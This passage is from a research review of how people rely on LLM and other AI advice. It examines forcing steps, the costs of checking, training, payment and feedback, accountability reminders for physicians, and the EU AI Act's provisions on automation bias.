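Effort also affects what people do once they suspect an error. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 annotators reviewed labels suggested by an AI. Annotators who had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a label corrected fewer labels than annotators without this requirement. The requirement made accepting a label easier than rejecting it.

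A forcing step can therefore lead people to accept more wrong advice if it adds work only for those who disagree with the AI. A hospital might cause this by asking doctors to justify overriding the AI's advice but not following it. Asking for a short reason in both cases would avoid that imbalance. The annotators were crowdworkers. Doctors and lawyers have stronger reasons to correct errors, but they are also more likely to be short of time.

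A simple calculation shows when a check is worth its cost. Let e be the share of the LLM's answers that are wrong, s the share of those errors that the check catches, L the loss from an error that gets through and t the cost of one check. Leaving aside right answers that the user wrongly rejects, the check pays for itself if:

e × s × L > t

Suppose the LLM misreads 5% of clauses, and that opening the clause takes two minutes and catches 90% of the misreadings. The check is worthwhile if an uncaught mistake would create more than about 44 minutes of work (2 ÷ 0.045). A wrong termination notice would create far more. Reading the whole contract takes two hours, so doing it for every answer is worthwhile only if a mistake would create more than 44 hours of work. If the LLM misread only 1% of clauses, the threshold for the two-minute check would rise to 3.7 hours. Firms that adopt better models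 may therefore reasonably check routine answers less, while still checking those that could do serious harm.

Some lawyers interviewed by Han and colleagues found that checking the LLM's work used up the time it saved. Deciding first added less time in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered before the AI and 631 when the AI answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who did not follow the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

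Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, which would save time and annoy people less. But the software would need to identify doubtful answers, and a model's confidence is not always a good guide to which those are. A firm could more easily choose cases by their stakes, for example by requiring a check of every clause that a client is about to act on.

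### Whether mandatory checks keep working

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a procedure in which accountants record their own estimate, see the LLM's answer linked to its sources, verify the evidence and document their conclusion. They acknowledge that mandatory checks can use up scarce time, become "ceremonial" or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. They have not tested the procedure on accountants, so it is unknown how serious these problems would be.

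Two studies suggest that people can still learn from an AI's advice after giving their own answer, despite any attachment to their first view. Yan's trainees changed a wrong answer to a right one in 19.5% of the cases where the advice was correct. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, after which their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

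However, the dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues and the Kenyan clinical officers often rejected correct advice after first recording their own view. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so neither shows that committing to an answer caused the resistance. An experiment to test this would need to vary the order and include enough correct advice to detect a modest loss from rejecting it.

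Whether checks become a formality is harder to establish, because a record that a lawyer opened a source does not show that the lawyer read it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempting to verify an answer from succeeding, and found that studies rarely measure verification separately from reliance. The distinction affects whether a check is worth the time. If the solicitor still spends two minutes on the clause but skims it and catches only 10% of the misreadings, a mistake would have to waste 400 minutes, instead of 44, to justify the check. The firm would also have a record that someone had verified the answer, which could make a partner less likely to look again.

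In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people who had to examine one assumption examined more than one on average. But they worked for about an hour and could earn a bonus for good feedback. A lawyer who has to answer the same question many times may do only the minimum.

None of the tests of forcing steps described here ran long enough to show habituation. The median participant in the experiment by Bo and colleagues finished in under 10 minutes, and the meal experiment took about 15. Both times are shorter than the roughly 20 minutes it took for complacency to appear in the flight simulator used by Parasuraman and colleagues. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues worked for an hour. Yan contacted the trainees again after two weeks, but they worked without AI that time, so the follow-up could not show whether judging first still protected them from misleading advice.

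Two annotation studies looked for changes over time, but with repeated exposure to AI suggestions rather than to forcing steps. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), the rate at which annotators accepted suggested labels barely changed, going from 73% to 72% in one group and from 68% to 69% in another. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) found no sign that people who marked translation errors came to depend more on the AI's hints over time. These results count against the idea that people always become less careful with repetition. But they may not apply to a solicitor who checks a clause in the middle of other work, because the annotators' whole job was to judge the text in front of them.

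A longer test would be feasible in a law firm or hospital. Researchers could randomly assign teams to decide first, to open a source or to work as usual for several months. They could plant a few harmless errors in the LLM's drafts and remove any that people missed before the work left the firm or hospital. The share of errors caught each month would show whether the checks were becoming less effective, and time records would show how long the checks took. The researchers would also have to count how often people rejected sound advice.

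## Tests of training, incentives and accountability

Training, incentives and accountability are meant to change the people who do the work, whereas a forcing step changes how they do it. A law firm could teach the solicitor how LLMs go wrong, which might help them spot more of the errors in the clauses they check. It could also pay a bonus for work without errors or make clear that the solicitor will answer for any mistake, and either might make them willing to check more clauses.

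### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets learn about AI and about making decisions when lives are at stake, so the comparison might show whether such an education reduces automation bias.

Participants had up to ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The AI was an aid for identifying military targets, not an LLM.

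On the easier aircraft, which people could identify without help, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation about half as often as the public did (3.9% of trials versus 9.0%). Judging by the number of trials, these percentages probably also count trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, gives estimates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

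Cadets and the public appeared about equally likely to reject correct advice, with rejections recorded in 44.4% and 45.1% of all trials. But only about half of the trials should have included correct advice, so the researchers seem to have counted a rejection in roughly 90% of those. They probably included everyone who kept their first answer, even people who had agreed with the AI from the start, which would make the figures a poor measure of underreliance.

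The comparison cannot show that training caused the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Cadets had chosen a military career and won a place at West Point. More of them were men (72%, compared with 43% of the public) and more studied science or technology. They took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

Cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The public therefore had good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

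Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Members of the public switched at almost the same rate under both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. At work, it would be sensible to give more weight to a system that had passed its tests, but doing so could not improve accuracy in the experiment because the researchers varied the description independently of whether the advice was right.

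### Training that shows people how an aid fails

A fair test of training would randomly assign some professionals to receive it, then give everyone some wrong advice. The BCG experiment came closest, and its trained consultants did no better on the case that GPT-4 got wrong. No published trial appears to have tested training on doctors or lawyers by planting errors in an LLM's advice. The trial with physicians in Pakistan could not measure the effect of training because all of them had received it.

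Older experiments with simpler aids suggest that training may help. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises several in which people ran a simulated industrial process. Those who saw the aid fail during training relied on it less afterwards. In a flight simulation that compared crews with individuals, participants who were taught what automation bias was and encouraged to verify the aid's output did better than those without this instruction and those who were only prompted to verify.

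These results suggest that training may reduce automation bias, although Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. But experiencing an aid's failures could also make people suspicious of its correct answers.

Courses in "AI literacy" often aim at general knowledge. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults who played the part of an LLM in training scored 55.2 on a questionnaire about their AI literacy, compared with 51.4 for a control group. The experiment tested persuasion, so it does not show whether they would accept fewer wrong answers. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found no correlation between students' ratings of their own AI literacy and how they relied on an AI's advice. One explanation it offers is that students may feel knowledgeable about AI but lack the skill to recognise unreliable output. A firm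 that judged its training by a questionnaire could therefore think the course had worked even if employees were catching no more errors than before.

A more direct approach is the "reliance drill", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among proposals for monitoring overreliance. A law firm could put a known error into an LLM's draft, see whether the solicitor caught it and then tell them about it. This would measure the solicitor's behaviour rather than their knowledge. It would also give them the experience of failure that seems to have helped in the process-control experiments. The firm would also have to count the sound passages the solicitor deleted.

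### Payment and immediate feedback

Drills would give professionals feedback they rarely get from ordinary work. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested feedback combined with payment, using seven puzzles of the kind in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

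In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

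People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Right answers therefore raised accuracy by about 25 points and wrong answers lowered it by about 14, so by the net-effect formula the chatbot would improve accuracy overall if it were right more than about 36% of the time. People with access to it were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

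Shaw and Nave ran another experiment with 450 people recruited online. They paid one group 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance to win $20 in a lottery, and told this group immediately whether each answer was right. The other group received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone could use the chatbot for all but one of the puzzles.

| Outcome | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
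|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. On these, people rejected more wrong answers and also accepted more right ones, which is unusual among the remedies tested so far. Sensitivity, as defined in signal detection theory, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2.

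The improvement may have had little to do with how people treated the chatbot. Their accuracy without it rose by 22 points, more than their accuracy with it did. They may have thought harder about every puzzle, or learned from the feedback that the first answer to come to mind was usually wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, people were less accurate than when they worked alone, by about 12 points without the bonus and feedback and 19 points with them. The larger gap could be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers.

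Shaw and Nave did not test the bonus and the feedback separately, so either could have produced most of the effect. The feedback was also unusually clear, because puzzle answers were marked right or wrong. Professionals often get less clear or slower feedback. Seeing outcomes did not correct the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, but a patient can recover despite a poor decision. A solicitor who misreads a termination clause may not learn of the mistake for years.

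When Shaw and Nave gave people a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, accuracy with the chatbot available fell from 51.9% to 38.9%. But people with the limit who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as those without one (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without).

### Willingness to say "I don't know"

The puzzles required an answer, but a professional can often decline to give one. A solicitor who is unsure about a clause, for example, can tell the client so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know. Across five experiments, 3,132 members of the public answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always say that they did not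 know.

The researchers chose questions that their LLM nearly always got wrong. In the last three experiments, some people earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined:

| Experiment | Unpaid, no AI | Unpaid, AI | Paid, no AI | Paid, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
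| Saved AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Confidence ratings added | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Payment rule repeated with each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. Payment increased them slightly when the researchers repeated the payment rule with each question, but people with the AI still gave them far less often than people without it.

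People with the AI also gave fewer right answers. Across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, 9.2% of responses were right with the AI and 27.5% without it, so the AI must have replaced some right answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid people with the AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

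Under the payment rule, answering a question earns money on average only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment that repeated the rule, paid participants without the AI got 27% of questions right and 32% wrong and declined to answer 41%, so they would have lost about 3 cents over six questions. Those with the AI got 16% right and 76% wrong and declined to answer 8%, so they would have lost about 36 cents.

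Payment made people more careful with the AI. Paid participants asked for its advice less often and answered correctly 5 to 7 percentage points more often than unpaid participants who had access to it. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a larger reward made people accept fewer wrong exits. The gain was smaller than the 15 points that Shaw and Nave found when the chatbot gave wrong answers. Feedback may have produced much of the gain in their study, but the tasks differed too much to be sure.

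Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants received no feedback, so they had no way of knowing that, and many had presumably used chatbots that answered most of their questions correctly. Taking the AI's answer rather than admitting ignorance may therefore have been reasonable. The experiments show what happens when people bring that habit to a subject where the model fails, but not how often they would say "I don't know" if the advice were usually right. In that case, fewer "I don't know" answers could be an improvement.

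Neither research team tested professionals. Doctors and lawyers have far more at stake than ten or twenty cents, which should make them check more. They also face patients and clients who expect an answer, which could make it harder to refuse an available answer.

### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

Professionals risk their reputation and sometimes their licence, so accountability may matter more to them than a bonus. Early research on accountability gave mixed results. According to Kupfer and colleagues, making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in flight simulations. But Mosier and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance.

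Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested accountability on 96 hospital physicians in China who used an LLM. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from the national licensing examination. They gave a first diagnosis, saw one from GPT-5.2 with its reasons and could then revise their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 24:

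- The control group read nothing about how responsibility was divided.
- The full-responsibility group read that the physician bore all of it.
- The equal-responsibility group read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally.
- The dynamic-responsibility group received reminders about accountability at the moments when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Right final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
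|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 4 points |

The dynamic group was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The equal group was 9.6 points less accurate, which could be due to chance, but its confidence was significantly further from its accuracy. The groups' first diagnoses had been about equally accurate, so the differences arose after the physicians saw the AI's advice.

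Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made almost no difference, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 10, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The physicians may also have already known they were responsible, since they usually expect to answer for their diagnoses. Lawyers expect to answer for their work too, yet some have cited invented cases in court filings despite the risk of sanctions.

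Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI more often, and changed their diagnoses more often, than those in the other two groups. The equal and dynamic groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, but the dynamic group's final accuracy was 22 points higher. Its physicians seem to have changed their diagnoses in the right cases more often than the equal group did.

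Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less vigilant, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt or report how often GPT-5.2 was right. If it was usually right, as one would expect of a recent model on examination questions, changing more answers should have helped the equal group. Each group had only 24 physicians, so part of the pattern may be due to chance.

The dynamic group may have succeeded more because of the reminder's timing than because of accountability. A message that appears when two opinions conflict makes the physician look at the case again, much as a forcing step does. Separating the two explanations would require another group that sees a neutral message, such as "please review the case", at the same moments. Liu and Wu add that physicians might learn to ignore the reminders over time.

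The experiment did not directly test automation bias, because the researchers planted no errors and did not report how often physicians followed wrong advice. Reminders given when a physician and the AI disagree would not help if both made the same mistake. Nobody in the simulation faced a lawsuit, so what physicians did after reading a statement about responsibility may differ from what they do when a patient could sue.

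Kupfer and colleagues ran an experiment in which people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system's dashboard. Participants who were told about possible system errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, but those who were reminded that they were responsible for the decision did not. More thorough checking was correlated with better choices of applicant.

### Awareness as a legal requirement

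Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act relies partly on awareness to counter automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include software for selecting job applicants, must supply them in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of this possible tendency and to disregard or override the output.

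These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even once they apply, they probably won't cover a solicitor who uses a general-purpose LLM to review a contract.

Kahn and colleagues quote a similar recommendation, from an international declaration on military AI, that states train personnel well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024.

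The effect of awareness on behaviour seems to depend on what people are aware of. The students in Skitka's flight simulation thought their aid's instructions were correct about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians followed wrong AI advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. The standard ChatGPT disclaimer had no measurable effect on medical students either.

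Raising awareness has worked better when people also had a way to check for errors or were encouraged to do so. Participants in the study by Kupfer and colleagues had the applicants' data, so those who worried about errors could look for them. The flight-simulation training that worked combined an explanation of automation bias with encouragement to verify. A provider could probably satisfy the wording of Article 14 on awareness with a clear notice and a short course, but only a test with planted errors could show whether the notice or the course leads people to catch more mistakes.
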